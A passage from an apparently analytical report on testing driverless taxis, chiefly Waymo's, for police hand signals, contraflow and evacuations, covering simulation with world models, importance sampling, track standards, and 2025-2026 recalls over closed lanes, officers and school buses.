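The simulated officer needs a script too. The officer might repeat the wave after three seconds, raise a palm if the car creeps forward at the wrong moment, and walk over after ten seconds. A real officer managing four lanes may do none of this, so testing with a patient simulated officer makes a hesitant car look better than it is.

### World models

A world model is a learned generator that produces sensor data for imagined driving scenes. In *The Waymo World Model*, Waymo (2026) describes one it built on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose model for generating interactive 3D environments. Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied collection of videos, and Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data to go with the camera images. Waymo aims to simulate events that its own cars have never recorded.

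A test can begin with a sentence such as "driving out of a raging fire". Engineers can also specify the road layout, the state of the traffic signals and what other road users do, or start from a recorded drive. The model generates what the car's cameras and lidar would detect, and the driving software chooses how to steer and brake, as it would on the road. The model then uses that choice to generate the next moment from the car's new position. In one of Waymo's examples, the simulation starts as a replay of a real event and switches to generated data while the car avoids a vehicle coming the wrong way.

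The other emergencies shown include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, a fire that the car drives out of, and a broken-down truck that faces the wrong way and blocks the road. None of the scenes includes an officer directing traffic or a reversed lane. Waymo gives no pass rates and doesn't say how many versions of each scene it ran. The examples are good evidence that Waymo can generate such scenes, but they don't show how reliably its cars handle them.

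The generated sensor data for the fire scene may also be wrong. Waymo's recordings probably contain little dense smoke, so the model had little data from which to learn how smoke affects lidar. A generated fire could look convincing on camera while the lidar data showed far too little interference from the smoke. Waymo mentions camera and lidar output but not radar, the sensor a car would depend on most in thick smoke. To check the generated data, a developer could simulate the tunnel where Ladstaedter and colleagues took their measurements and compare the distances at which each sensor loses its targets.

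An officer's wave is hard to generate for a different reason. If the model draws an ambiguous gesture and the car hesitates, the fault may lie with the model. Developers could show the clips to licensed drivers and discard any they can't interpret. The simulation also has to stay consistent throughout the encounter, which can last a minute or more at a busy junction. Waymo says longer scenes need more computing and are harder to keep stable, and it has built a more efficient version of the model for them.

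The model's most promising feature for evacuations may be its ability to use ordinary video. Waymo says it can turn dashcam or phone footage into a simulation with both camera and lidar data, and that this gives the most realistic results because the scene really happened. People have filmed their escapes from wildfires, so a developer could use real smoke, congestion and officers that its fleet never encountered, although the model would still have to estimate the lidar data.

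### Testing rare scenes often, and correcting for it

In simulation a developer can repeat a rare scene as often as it likes, but the share of failed tests then no longer matches the failure rate on the road. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each failure a weight. After N tests, the estimated failure rate is:

(1/N) × Σ failure(x) × p(x)/q(x)

Here x is a scene with all its details, and failure(x) is 1 if the car fails in that scene and 0 if it doesn't. p(x) is the scene's frequency in real traffic, and q(x) is its frequency in the tests. If a scene is 100 times as common in the tests as on the road, each failure in it counts as a hundredth of a failure.

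Suppose a van half hides the police officer in one of every 1,000 encounters. The developer runs 1,000 tests and puts the van in 500 of them. The car fails 100 of those and none of the others. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, so the estimate is (1/1,000) × 100 × 0.002 = 0.0002, which is one failure in 5,000 encounters. A fleet would need about 500,000 real encounters to collect 100 failures.

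The reduction in tests depends on knowing where the car is likely to fail. In the example, the 500 tests passed with the officer in full view rule out only failure rates above about 0.6%, which is 30 times the final estimate. They could easily miss an occasional fault in ordinary encounters, but a large fleet can measure those encounters on the road, which makes this less of a concern.

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) showed how much time the method could save in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in Nature. They surrounded the car under test with simulated vehicles that mostly drove like recorded human drivers. At critical moments, a neural network decided whether one of these vehicles should do something dangerous. Critical events were also scarce in the network's training data, a problem Liu and Feng call the curse of rarity, so the team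 removed the uneventful moments and joined the critical ones together. They then weighted the test results to recover an unbiased crash rate.

The team tried this with a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks, adding the other traffic by computer. They reported that it sped up the evaluation by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. If the same gain applied to fatal crashes, the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would shrink to between 2,750 and 275,000.

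### The missing frequencies

Feng, Sun and colleagues could estimate p(x) because recordings of normal traffic show how often drivers brake suddenly or cut in. Nobody has such recordings of evacuations. A developer would need to know how often police reverse a lane, and how often during those reversals there is smoke, a vehicle hides the officer or the cones are missing. Some states go more than a decade between reversals, so past events are too few to supply these numbers.

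The estimate is only as accurate as p(x). In the example above, if the van hides the officer in one encounter in 100 instead of one in 1,000, the same test results for the same car imply one failure in 500 encounters. If the van hides the officer in one encounter in 10,000, they imply one failure in 50,000.

A developer can try a range of plausible frequencies and check whether its decision would change. It can also avoid the problem by setting a standard for each type of scene. If the failure rate is below 1% in every type, it is below 1% overall, whatever p(x) is. Showing this takes at least 299 runs without a failure for each type, which is practical in simulation but hardly on a track. It also assumes that the list of types is complete. If nobody thinks of a turnaround past "wrong way" signs at night, the car won't be tested on it.

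### How Waymo tests collision avoidance

Waymo's Collision Avoidance Testing programme, which Kusano and colleagues describe as it stood in 2022, tests how a car responds when another road user suddenly does something dangerous, such as running a red light. The programme doesn't weight scenarios by how often they occur, because it aims to cover the kinds of conflict a car might meet, not to predict an overall crash rate.

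Engineers built the scenarios by combining types of road user, starting positions, manoeuvres, road features and traffic controls, and discarding combinations that could not lead to a conflict. They compared the list with national crash databases, studies that filmed people's everyday driving, dashcam video and Waymo's own recordings. They staged many of the scenarios on a closed track, using mannequins where a person would be in danger, and turned the sensor data into simulations. When a scenario was too fast or impractical to stage, they simulated the sensor data instead of recording it. The set for San Francisco and central Phoenix contained more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of which involved a pedestrian or cyclist.

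Waymo checked how complete the set was by reviewing 419 simulated collisions from road testing, each following a test driver's takeover. The set did not cover 106 (about 25%) of them. In 46 of these, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in a way the engineers had not anticipated. The engineers added the missing scenarios, as they should, but this method only finds scenarios that the fleet encounters. If a careful list missed a quarter of these conflicts from ordinary city driving, a list of evacuation scenes that nobody can check against real drives probably has larger gaps.

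The tests compare the software with a model of a sober human driver who watches the conflict develop. The model's reaction time comes from recordings of people who had their eyes on the road. The tests simulate the model braking without swerving, swerving left and swerving right, and count only the best result. No real driver is this attentive all the time. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, replacing the driver who had to respond with this model prevented 84% of the serious injury risk.

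Waymo's software met the standard, which requires it to do at least as well as the model on the number of both collisions and events likely to cause serious injury. It must do so in each of 35 groups of similar scenarios, and also for all vehicles combined and for all pedestrians and cyclists combined. Scoring each group separately prevents good results in one kind of conflict from hiding bad results in another, as they could in a single average.

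The engineers also checked whether the simulator could be trusted. Before starting each driverless service, they repeated about 70 scenarios on a track with the same software, and they required the simulator to predict at least as many collisions as happened on the track. They also reran the whole San Francisco and Phoenix set with simulated light fog. A developer could do the same with smoke if it had good enough measurements to simulate smoke correctly.

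### Why avoiding a collision is not the same as obeying

If an officer waves a waiting taxi into the oncoming lane and the taxi stays where it is, it hits nothing and so passes a collision test. The attentive human model would also hit nothing, whether it went or stayed. Comparing collisions therefore cannot show whether a car obeys the officer.

Like the published crash rates, the scoring leaves out most of the harm a stopped car can cause. Waymo's collision count excludes crashes while its car is stationary, and the method does not estimate the risk that a car that stops to avoid one vehicle will be hit by another. These choices are sensible for a test of emergency braking and steering, but in a wildfire evacuation they would favour a car that blocked the only lane out of town.

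Waymo does not rely on this programme alone. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes various scenario tests, some of which check basic driving skills the car needs in its operating area. These tests may well cover following officers' directions, but Waymo does not appear to have published results for them.

To test whether a car obeys an order, testers need to set the correct response in advance. According to DGITM (2022), a method document from the French transport ministry, testers should in theory specify both the order and the expected response in scenarios with police or a priority vehicle. For ordinary traffic hazards, they can leave the response open and judge it afterwards. A collision test can accept any manoeuvre that ends without contact, but in a contraflow test the car has to enter the lane the officer indicated within a reasonable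 time and stay in it until the order lapses. Engineers would need police officers to tell them what a reasonable time is.

### Test tracks in Michigan and China

Staged tests avoid the doubt about simulated sensors because the car, the road and the people are real. *Safety Assessment for Highly Automated Vehicles* (Liu, 2023) describes Mcity, at the University of Michigan, as the world's first proving ground built specifically for connected and automated vehicles. Mcity opened in 2015, and its director is Liu, one of the researchers who described the curse of rarity.

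Mcity has developed a two-part assessment, partly because companies keep their own testing programmes private. The "Driver's License Test" checks basic competence with randomly generated scenarios, which makes it harder for developers to tune their software to a known course. The "Driving Intelligence Test" uses scenarios representing those that most often lead to crashes, injuries and deaths. According to an opinion article in The Hill that promotes the programme, it includes roughly 50 tests and hundreds of scenarios. The article also reports that several commercial systems took the licence test, which exposed several faults that their developers had to correct.

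An independent test that finds faults in commercial software is clearly worth having. But choosing scenarios by how often they cause crashes gives low priority to rare situations and to those where cars usually fail by standing still, and an officer's order in an evacuation fits both descriptions. The set-up that Feng, Sun and colleagues used would suit contraflow better, because a real person could direct a real car on the track while a computer simulated the dozens of fleeing vehicles that would be expensive and dangerous to stage with real cars.

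China has detailed standards for track tests, but the State Administration for Market Regulation's *GB/T 41798-2022* (2022), a national standard in force since May 2023, does not include police gestures. According to *Interpretation of the National Standard GB/T 41798-2022* by Feng, Wang and colleagues (2024), its traffic signal tests cover speed limit signs, bends, stop signs and three kinds of traffic light. Other tests cover roadworks, tunnels, pedestrians and emergency braking. The car must pass each test three times out of three, normally in good weather and normal light. Feng, Wang and colleagues concede that passing cannot guarantee that a car will cope with all complex traffic.

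The Beijing Municipal Administration for Market Regulation's draft standard, *Technical specification for closed test site of intelligent connected vehicle*, has 44 test items but again none for police gestures. Two optional items are fairly close to contraflow. In one, a lane sign switches between "left turn" and "straight on", and the car must choose its lane to match. In the other, an overtaking car comes towards the test car in the test car's lane and forces it to stop. The test car must avoid a collision and move off within three seconds of the lane clearing.

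Beijing's draft also shows how a track test can reward the wrong behaviour for an evacuation. In one test, cones block every lane. The car passes if it avoids them and signals that it has reached the limits of its design, even if it stops in the road first. Under another rule in the draft, a car fails if it stops for no clear reason. That would be useful on an escape route, but the rule covers only stops where nothing prevents the car from driving normally, so it would not apply in contraflow, where something always does.

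A Chinese standard for simulation tests, the China Road Traffic Safety Association's *Requirement and method of simulation test for compliance with traffic rules* (2025), has a separate item for obeying traffic police at the scene. The simulator must be able to show officers' gestures, and the standard lists eight, including "stop", "change lane", "pull over" and "slow down". Each test needs at least three runs. A car fails if it breaks a traffic rule, is at least equally to blame for a crash, or creates an unreasonable risk, for example by braking hard unnecessarily.

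This is much closer to what an evacuation test requires, because a car fails if it disobeys the officer. But the standard still has gaps. Testers choose the items to match the conditions the developer designed the car to drive in, so a developer could presumably leave gestures out. The list of conditions includes lanes that change direction at set times, but its weather section includes fog and dust but not smoke. None of the eight gestures is an instruction to use the oncoming lane.

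The association's standard is voluntary, but from July 2027 manufacturers will have to carry out simulation, track and road tests during development, according to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide, reports that a mandatory test of compliance with traffic rules went out for public consultation in September 2026.

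### Austin's offer

The people who direct traffic at emergencies could help design and run the tests. At a city meeting in Austin in 2026, Battalion Chief Matt Holmes said the fire department had offered to act out training scenarios with Waymo. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin first responders raise concerns about self-driving vehicles* quotes him as saying that crews would set up hose lines and intersections and give hand signals. Holmes added that Waymo had "yet to take us up on that".

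Waymo replied that it continually updates its emergency preparedness, uses feedback from local partners and will keep working with Austin's leaders. It also said it had met council members and more than 15 city officials. As Fox 7 reports it, the reply does not address the offer.

Waymo may have reasons for declining. By 2022 it had already staged pedestrians breaking out of a crowd on its own closed tracks, and it may test hand signals there too. A single session with one fire crew would also provide little statistical evidence.

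The offer still looks like an inexpensive and valuable way to find faults, though. Firefighters know better than an actor trained in the official gestures how their colleagues signal when they are tired, carrying equipment or looking the other way. They would also bring objects that the track standards leave out, such as hoses. A hose lying across a road is low and thin, so software might class it as safe to drive over. One afternoon of testing could show whether that happens. Waymo could then turn the recordings into simulated scenes and rerun them with every release, as it already does with data from its own tracks.

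### A test matrix for one contraflow scene

Even a single scene, such as the officer waving a taxi into the left-hand lane, needs a lot of testing. The table shows a possible test matrix, with the details a tester might vary.

| Factor | Versions to test | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cue | A wave alone; a wave with a lit baton; a wave beside a line of cones; a wave while other cars already use the lane; a wave from a bystander with no authority | 5 |
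| Visibility | Clear daylight; night; smoke with 100 m visibility; smoke with 50 m visibility | 4 |
| Position of the person signalling | Middle of the junction; kerb; beside a stopped car; far side of the junction | 4 |
| Occlusion | None; a van hides the person for three seconds; a van hides one arm throughout | 3 |
| Map | Shows the lane's normal direction; shows the lane as closed; shows the lane as reversed | 3 |

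These factors give 5 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 720 combinations. Running each three times, as in the Chinese standards, makes 2,160 runs. At 15 minutes each to set up and drive on a track, they would take 540 hours, or about 68 eight-hour days. Half of the runs also need outdoor smoke at a controlled density, which is difficult on a windy day. Adding one more factor with four versions, such as the kind of uniform, would raise the number of combinations to 2,880.

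The tests include a bystander to show whether the car obeys anyone who waves. In most of those 144 combinations, the taxi should stay out of the oncoming lane. But if the operator has already confirmed the lane reversal and updated the map, the taxi may be right to enter that lane, whoever is waving. The testers have to agree with the police on what the car should do in such cases before the first run, or they will be tempted to accept whatever it does.

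For each run, testers should also record whether the taxi detected the person, whether it treated the wave as an order, whether the planner had a permitted path into the lane, and whether the taxi requested remote assistance, so that the developer knows what to fix if the taxi freezes.

If the taxi passes all 2,160 runs, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 0.14%, assuming all 720 combinations are equally common. The limit for any one combination, tested only three times, is still 63%. Repeated runs on the same track with the same software are also far from independent, so the true limits are higher.

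A practical compromise is to run all 720 combinations many times in simulation and stage only a sample. Testers often choose a sample in which every pair of versions occurs together at least once, for example "smoke with 50 m visibility" and "a van hides one arm". Here that takes at least 20 combinations, because cue and visibility alone have 20 pairings. Staging 24 combinations three times each takes 72 runs and 18 hours on the track. Some faults appear only when three or more conditions occur together, such as a lit baton at night with an outdated map. A sample chosen by pairs can miss these faults, so testers have to find them in simulation.

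The staged runs would mainly check the simulator, as Waymo's 70 or so track tests did for collisions. For contraflow, the simulator should predict at least as many disobeyed orders as occur on the track. If the taxi obeys in simulation but freezes in front of a real firefighter, the developer has to find what the simulator left out before relying on its results for the 696 combinations that nobody staged.

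## Incident records: officers' directions and closed lanes

A staged test covers only the failures that somebody thought to stage. Records of real incidents can reveal others, and some describe step by step how a driverless car went wrong in front of an officer or a row of cones. In the United States, the most detailed public records come from safety recalls, in which a maker formally reports a safety defect to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and explains how it will fix it. For a driverless taxi, the fix is often a software update, so the car can stay in service. Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo filed four recalls over officers' directions, closed lanes and school buses.

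### The officer hidden by traffic

Recall 26E087 concerns manual traffic control and covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently Waymo's entire fleet, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. It stems from a crash on 8 May 2026, which TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* describes from the filing. A Waymo car approached a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. An officer signalled it to stop, and it stopped at the line. Cross traffic then came between the car and the officer. When the junction looked clear, the car drove in and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

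A crash report that Waymo sent to NHTSA almost certainly describes the same event, though the public copy gives only the month. The report, which appears in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), places the crash in Austin, just after 10 a.m. The Waymo was heading west. One of the officers had directed a southbound car into the junction from the Waymo's right. The Waymo, reported at 8 mph, slowed to give way, but the two cars' front corners hit each other. Waymo reported no injuries, but both cars needed towing.

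The two accounts are consistent, but a reader of the crash report alone would miss the fault. According to the crash report, the car stopped and went on after the cross traffic had cleared, as a careful driver would at an ordinary junction. The report doesn't mention that an officer had ordered the car to stop, or that the car had lost sight of the officer. Those facts became public six months later, with the recall.

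The car had detected the officer, read the signal as "stop" and applied it to its own lane. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports Waymo's finding that the system then did not fully maintain the order while the officer was temporarily out of view. If software acts only on what the sensors currently detect, it returns to the ordinary rules when the officer is hidden, and those rules will often let a waiting car go at a junction that looks clear.

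Storing the order until an officer releases the car does not fully solve the problem, because traffic can hide the release as easily as it hid the officer. A 12 m bus crossing at 5 m/s blocks a line of sight for 2.4 seconds, long enough to hide a quick wave. A car that missed the wave would stay put until the officer repeated it. If the software dropped the order after a fixed time, a long queue of lorries could block the view for longer than that, and the May crash could happen again. The car could also request remote assistance once the officer had been out of view for several seconds, but the assistant's view would be blocked too.

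Remembering the officer could have prevented the crash, but so could more caution. The Waymo entered the junction although a large obstruction hid part of it. A driver who had forgotten the officer might still have crept forward until the view was clear. The crossing driver had good reason to expect the Waymo to stay where it was, since an officer who sends one stream of traffic through a junction normally holds back the other.

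Waymo recorded the crash as within the car's operational design domain, so the company designed the car to handle junctions where police direct traffic. A staged test in which a van hides the officer for a few seconds would probably have exposed the fault.

Waymo sent out an update between mid-September and 6 November, according to TecnoAndroid and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. It filed the recall on 19 November. TecnoAndroid attributes the late disclosure partly to Waymo's discussions with NHTSA about how the cars should handle officers' signals.

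The fleet drove about 3.9 million miles a week, or some 70 million miles between the crash and the first updates. If it met an officer directing traffic once per 100,000 miles (a rate invented for illustration), it had about 700 such encounters. Tiền Phong reports that the May crash is the only collision Waymo has linked to the fault. So the fault may rarely lead to a crash, perhaps because the officer usually comes back into view before the junction clears. But the collision count excludes cars that moved off without permission and hit nothing.

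### Twenty-four cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo has had more recorded problems with closed freeway lanes than with officers at junctions. In the spring of 2026, the company reported 13 entries into freeway construction zones in a recall filing that NHTSA published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In the autumn, it reported 11 entries into closed freeway lanes, according to Tiền Phong's account of recall 26E086.

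| Dates in 2026 | Cars that entered closed lanes | What Waymo did next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 and 19 April | 6, in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures |
| 18 May | 7, in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again, filed recall 26E035 and updated the software in June |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Tightened the cars' operating limits on 6 November |
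| 9 November | 3 | Added restrictions on 10 and 11 November, paused all freeway driving and filed recall 26E086 |

In Phoenix, the cars drove past ramp closure signs and into construction zones the road authorities had planned in advance. In the Bay Area, they drove between the cones that closed off the adjacent lane. Elliot Slade, a passenger, described a ride that May to CBS News in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. He and his fiancée were going home from San Mateo to San Francisco when their car sped through a construction zone with the police in pursuit. Slade remembered merging lanes, lights, construction signs and the car accelerating. The car eventually left the highway and drove into a residential neighbourhood.

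The June filing gives two possible causes, joined by "and/or": failing to recognise the construction zone and "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". Suppose a lorry begins to drift into the car's lane, and the only free space is beyond a row of cones. A planner that gives the lorry a heavy penalty and the cones a light one will steer between the cones, even if the software has identified every cone correctly. More training images of cones wouldn't change that choice. The filing doesn't give the number of cars affected by each cause, so an outsider can't tell whether the main problem was detection or the planner's priorities.

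Recall 26E035 covered 3,871 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation system. The update was meant to recognise freeway construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car when it detected it might be in one. Waymo also changed its procedures to identify planned closures and to let remote assistants do more once a car was inside a zone. It began updating the cars on 16 June, started returning to freeways on 25 June and finished the updates by 29 June.

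According to Tiền Phong, eight Waymo cars entered closed lanes from 1 October onward after failing to identify closures marked by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles. Waymo tightened its operating limits on 6 November to make further entries less likely, but three days later three more cars drove into a construction zone marked with cones. The company reported no collisions or injuries in any of the 11 cases.

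California's DMV then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Rivers quotes a department spokesperson as saying that the cars' repeated entries into active construction zones "pose an imminent hazard to public safety". The ban applied only in California, but by 17 November Waymo had stopped freeway driving nationwide, though its taxis kept running on city streets. Before the pause, Waymo had used freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

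Recall 26E086 covers the same 4,488 vehicles as the recall over officers' signals, including those with the sixth-generation system. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime.

At least 15 of the 24 entries happened on just three days, with five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November. Cars with the same software probably met the same cones and made the same mistake. If the first entry on each day had raised an alarm, Waymo could have drawn a geofence, a mapped boundary that the fleet must not cross, around the closure before the next car arrived.

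Construction closures should be much easier to handle than improvised contraflow because crews usually plan them and mark them with standard cones and signs.

The remedy might make contraflow harder to handle. A car has to stay on its own side of the cones in a construction zone, but an officer may wave it through a gap in them during an evacuation. Software that gives cones higher priority will be safer around road crews, but it could fail to follow the officer's order unless engineers rank that order above the cones. A developer should test both situations after every such update.

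### The traffic break on Interstate 280

On 6 November 2026, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in California came up behind a highway patrol car running a traffic break. Rivers reports that the Waymo tried to overtake and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked that path too. Hogan notes that the officers held the Waymo back, and doubts that it would have hit anything, because Waymo's cars are good at avoiding obstacles. Hogan thinks the greater danger is that a car that gets past will drive down a road that police or construction workers believe is empty.

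To respond correctly, the software has to infer that the swerving patrol car closes every lane, including those it isn't in. Otherwise, it will treat the shoulder as free space.

Waymo finished updating its cars to handle officers' signals on the same day. That update concerned people directing traffic by hand, so it presumably didn't cover an officer who gives the order by swerving a patrol car. The June remedy also improved the response to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. Neither change, then, seems to cover a traffic break on an open freeway. The law and most drivers treat orders given by hand and by patrol car in much the same way, but Waymo had dealt with them as separate faults.

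News reports disagree about the order of events that week. Rivers says three entries into a construction zone happened the day before the traffic break, but the dates Rivers gives from the filing put three entries on 9 November, three days after the break. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports three entries in Burlingame on separate occasions. If these are the 9 November entries, they happened after Waymo had tightened its limits and reflect worse on those limits than Rivers's order would suggest.

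### Does fixing one case at a time work?

Hogan expects driverless cars to learn to handle unusual situations "recall by recall", much as people learn from experience. A Waymo spokesperson told Engadget that the November recalls were a standard part of validating and refining the technology as the company expands. The longest public trial of this approach involves school buses.

American drivers generally must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, and wait until the lights stop and the arm folds in. In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed down and then drove on too early. Waymo explained why in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A feature kept the cars from obstructing priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted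 other road users' intentions. After the change, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and moved the car to make room.

The feature that made the cars make room had been in use for some time without causing this trouble, until an update to a different part of the system exposed the fault. A car could therefore have passed a school-bus test in July and failed it in September. Likewise, if a test showed that the early November software stores an officer's order to stop, the developer would still need to repeat the test with later releases.

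Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September, identified the behaviour in October and updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It counted 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The new software no longer prioritized clearing the way for a bus over staying stopped for it.

Violations continued, and on 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether an earlier recall had worked. The agency said most of the incidents reported to it had happened after the fix was complete, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

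This shows that the update did not end the problem, but not that it was useless. The first known case came 56 days before the end of the update, and the query opened 354 days after it. If the cars had kept passing stopped buses at a constant daily rate, about 86% of the incidents would have come after the update. Even if the update had cut the daily rate by 80%, 56% of them would have. These figures are rough, because school holidays in the later period would lower them and growth in the fleet would raise them. To judge the update, NHTSA needs to know how many stopped school buses the cars met before and after it.

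The later violations may also have other causes. NHTSA opened its original investigation in 2025 after a media report of a single incident, in which a Waymo came out of a side street to the right of a stopped bus and crossed in front of it. An update that stops cars from making room for a bus wouldn't necessarily help a car that approached from the side and failed to recognize that the bus's signals applied to it.

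The closed-lane figures also leave it unclear whether the June update helped. Waymo recorded 13 entries into closed lanes in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. But Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring and its service has grown since, so the rate per freeway mile may have fallen. CBS News reports that it added freeways in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles in 2025, and by November 2026 it was also using them in Miami and Austin. A possible fall in the rate did not satisfy the California DMV, which objected that the entries kept recurring.

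Waymo has also tried keeping its cars away from hazards, which ought to be more dependable than teaching them to handle hazards. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) describes a recall of 3,791 taxis, filed on 30 April, because the software might let them slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. Waymo tightened its weather restrictions while it worked on a full remedy. But a restriction works only if the operator knows where the hazard is or keeps its cars off that whole class of road. The limits of 6 November still allowed some freeway driving and failed within three days. The national pause allows none, so it should hold, but it also prevents a car from using a freeway to escape a fire.

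On this evidence, fixing faults one at a time is necessary but too narrow. In the school-bus fault and at least some of the spring lane entries, the software put another reasonable aim ahead of staying stopped or staying out. In Austin, too, the car had a sound reason to stop and then acted as if that reason no longer applied. Waymo might prevent more failures by keeping every signal to stop or keep out in force, whether it comes from an officer, a bus, a patrol car or a row of cones, until one of a few listed events cancels it. More cars would then stay stopped for too long, which can be just as harmful in an evacuation.

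Whether separate repairs could ever be enough depends on how many different ways officers and crews close roads, which is Koopman's heavy-tail problem. The 2026 record isn't enough to answer this question, although the traffic break occurred on the same day Waymo completed its update for hand signals.

### Successes and near misses that nobody counts

Recall filings and crash reports describe failures and mostly leave out successes, so they don't show how often the cars fail. Waymo's 11 entries into closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November would be a failure rate of 1.1% if its cars encountered 1,000 such lanes in that period, but 0.011% if they encountered 100,000. Both totals are invented, and only Waymo has the recordings needed to work out the real one.

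A self-driving car's correct response to an officer can appear in crash records only because another vehicle hit the car. Another crash report on Platform Aeronaut describes a Waymo in Los Angeles in January 2026 that was approaching a green light when it began to slow for a uniformed officer, who was standing partly in the road and directing traffic. It stopped before the junction, partly in the next lane, and an SUV behind it clipped its rear corner. The car evidently gave the officer some weight against the green light. The report doesn't specify whether the officer was holding traffic back or waving it through, so it is unclear whether the Waymo was right to stop.

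Crash reports to NHTSA, like Waymo's published crash rates, can miss a car that blocks a lane or ignores an officer without hitting anything. City agencies record some of these cases. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which summarises an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, reports that San Francisco's bus drivers have logged more than 100 problems with Waymo cars, and that the city's emergency management department logs dozens of incidents a month. Police in Austin also described cars that drove into areas officers had closed. These logs help check Waymo's figures, but a driver or dispatcher must have time to write them, which is least likely during a large emergency.

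Public attention also affects which cases are recorded. People are more likely to film a car that tries to overtake a line of police than one that waits behind them. NHTSA's first school-bus investigation began with a media report, and passengers like Slade talk to reporters about rides that frightened them. Videos are therefore a good way to discover kinds of failure that nobody had considered, but they are nearly useless for estimating how common those failures are. Waymo's internal monitoring depends less on witnesses, and it detected the first known school-bus case, for which the police had issued no citation. But the company decides which events to attribute to a defect and when to report them.

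Outside accounts can also blame the software for something it didn't do. At a fire scene in San Antonio, a human was driving the Waymo, so the incident is not evidence about the automated system, though a bystander could easily have thought the car was driverless. In Phoenix, Waymo's account of an incident involving police tape differed from the local report. The car's recordings could probably resolve such a disagreement, but Waymo holds them.

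All these cases involve Waymo, partly because it drives so much. The Los Angeles Times reported in May 2026 that Tesla and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had yet to match its scale and reach. The Chinese company Baidu runs its robotaxis mainly outside the United States, where NHTSA's reporting rules don't apply. Comparing the companies by their number of incidents would therefore be unfair to Waymo. A rival that had driven one-fiftieth as far on the same kinds of road, and failed at the same rate, could expect about half an incident where Waymo had 24. It would have roughly a 62% chance of having none, if the incidents were independent. Having no incidents over that distance would therefore be very weak evidence that the rival's cars handle closed lanes any better.

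## Incidents and evacuation studies: fires, reversed traffic and many cars stopping at once

Most of the failures behind Waymo's recalls involved one car, or a few cars at the same row of cones. An evacuation can be harder, because officers may reverse the traffic on a whole road and every driverless car in the area may need help at once. Waymo has faced these two problems separately. In August 2025, one of its cars had to turn back from a highway fire, and that December hundreds of its cars were driving in San Francisco when nearly a third of the city lost power.

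### The fire beside Interstate 280

Just before 5 p.m. on 30 August 2025, a burning car set fire to the grass beside Interstate 280 in Woodside, California. The flames jumped the highway, which was closed in both directions. The Almanac, a local newspaper, reports that highway patrol officers escorted stranded southbound cars the wrong way back to an exit. A Waymo with one passenger in the back seat was among them.

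The Waymo at first tried to keep going south. Isaiah Narciso, a driver stuck in the same traffic who filmed the car, said it pulled onto the shoulder, apparently to get round the queue. It then had to reverse, because officers had told the drivers ahead to turn round and come back along the shoulder. Eventually an officer got into the driver's seat, drove the car the wrong way off the freeway and left it in a park-and-ride lot.

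Accounts differ on how the officer came to drive the car. Libero's *Robotaxi nel caos* summarises a March 2026 TechCrunch investigation, which found that Waymo's remote support could not get the car out and that the company called 911 to ask for officers to drive it. According to The Almanac, an officer called Waymo and got permission to drive. Both may be true, since an officer responding to a 911 call would still need Waymo to release the car.

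The car probably failed in two ways. First, it kept heading south after either missing or misreading the officers' order, and the public record doesn't show which. Later, Waymo's staff knew the car had to go back, since they asked the police to drive it there, but they had no way to make it go. More training data on gestures would not have helped at that point.

The software presumably reversed the car itself. Nobody was in the driver's seat when it reversed, and Waymo told a US senator that its remote staff had never moved a car on American roads, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. The software could back away from an obstruction, but it could not turn round and drive forwards against the direction of the lane. A highway patrol spokesperson said the car was never in autonomous mode while it drove the wrong way, which is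 consistent with this account if the statement excludes the reversing.

Waymo's assistants can sometimes draw a path for a car to follow. On Interstate 280, their tools may not have allowed a path against the traffic direction, the software may have rejected one, or company rules may have stopped them from trying. Waymo could find out which by replaying its recording of the drive. The recording is also useful for testing because it shows a real turnaround with officers. Narciso hoped Waymo would use the incident to create new test cases.

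The rescue took an officer away from an evacuation. TechCrunch identified at least six cases in which police or firefighters had to drive Waymo cars away from emergencies. One stuck car is manageable, but ten in the queue would have taken up 100 minutes of a highway patrol officer's time, assuming, for illustration, that each took ten minutes to move.

### What the Camp Fire demanded of drivers

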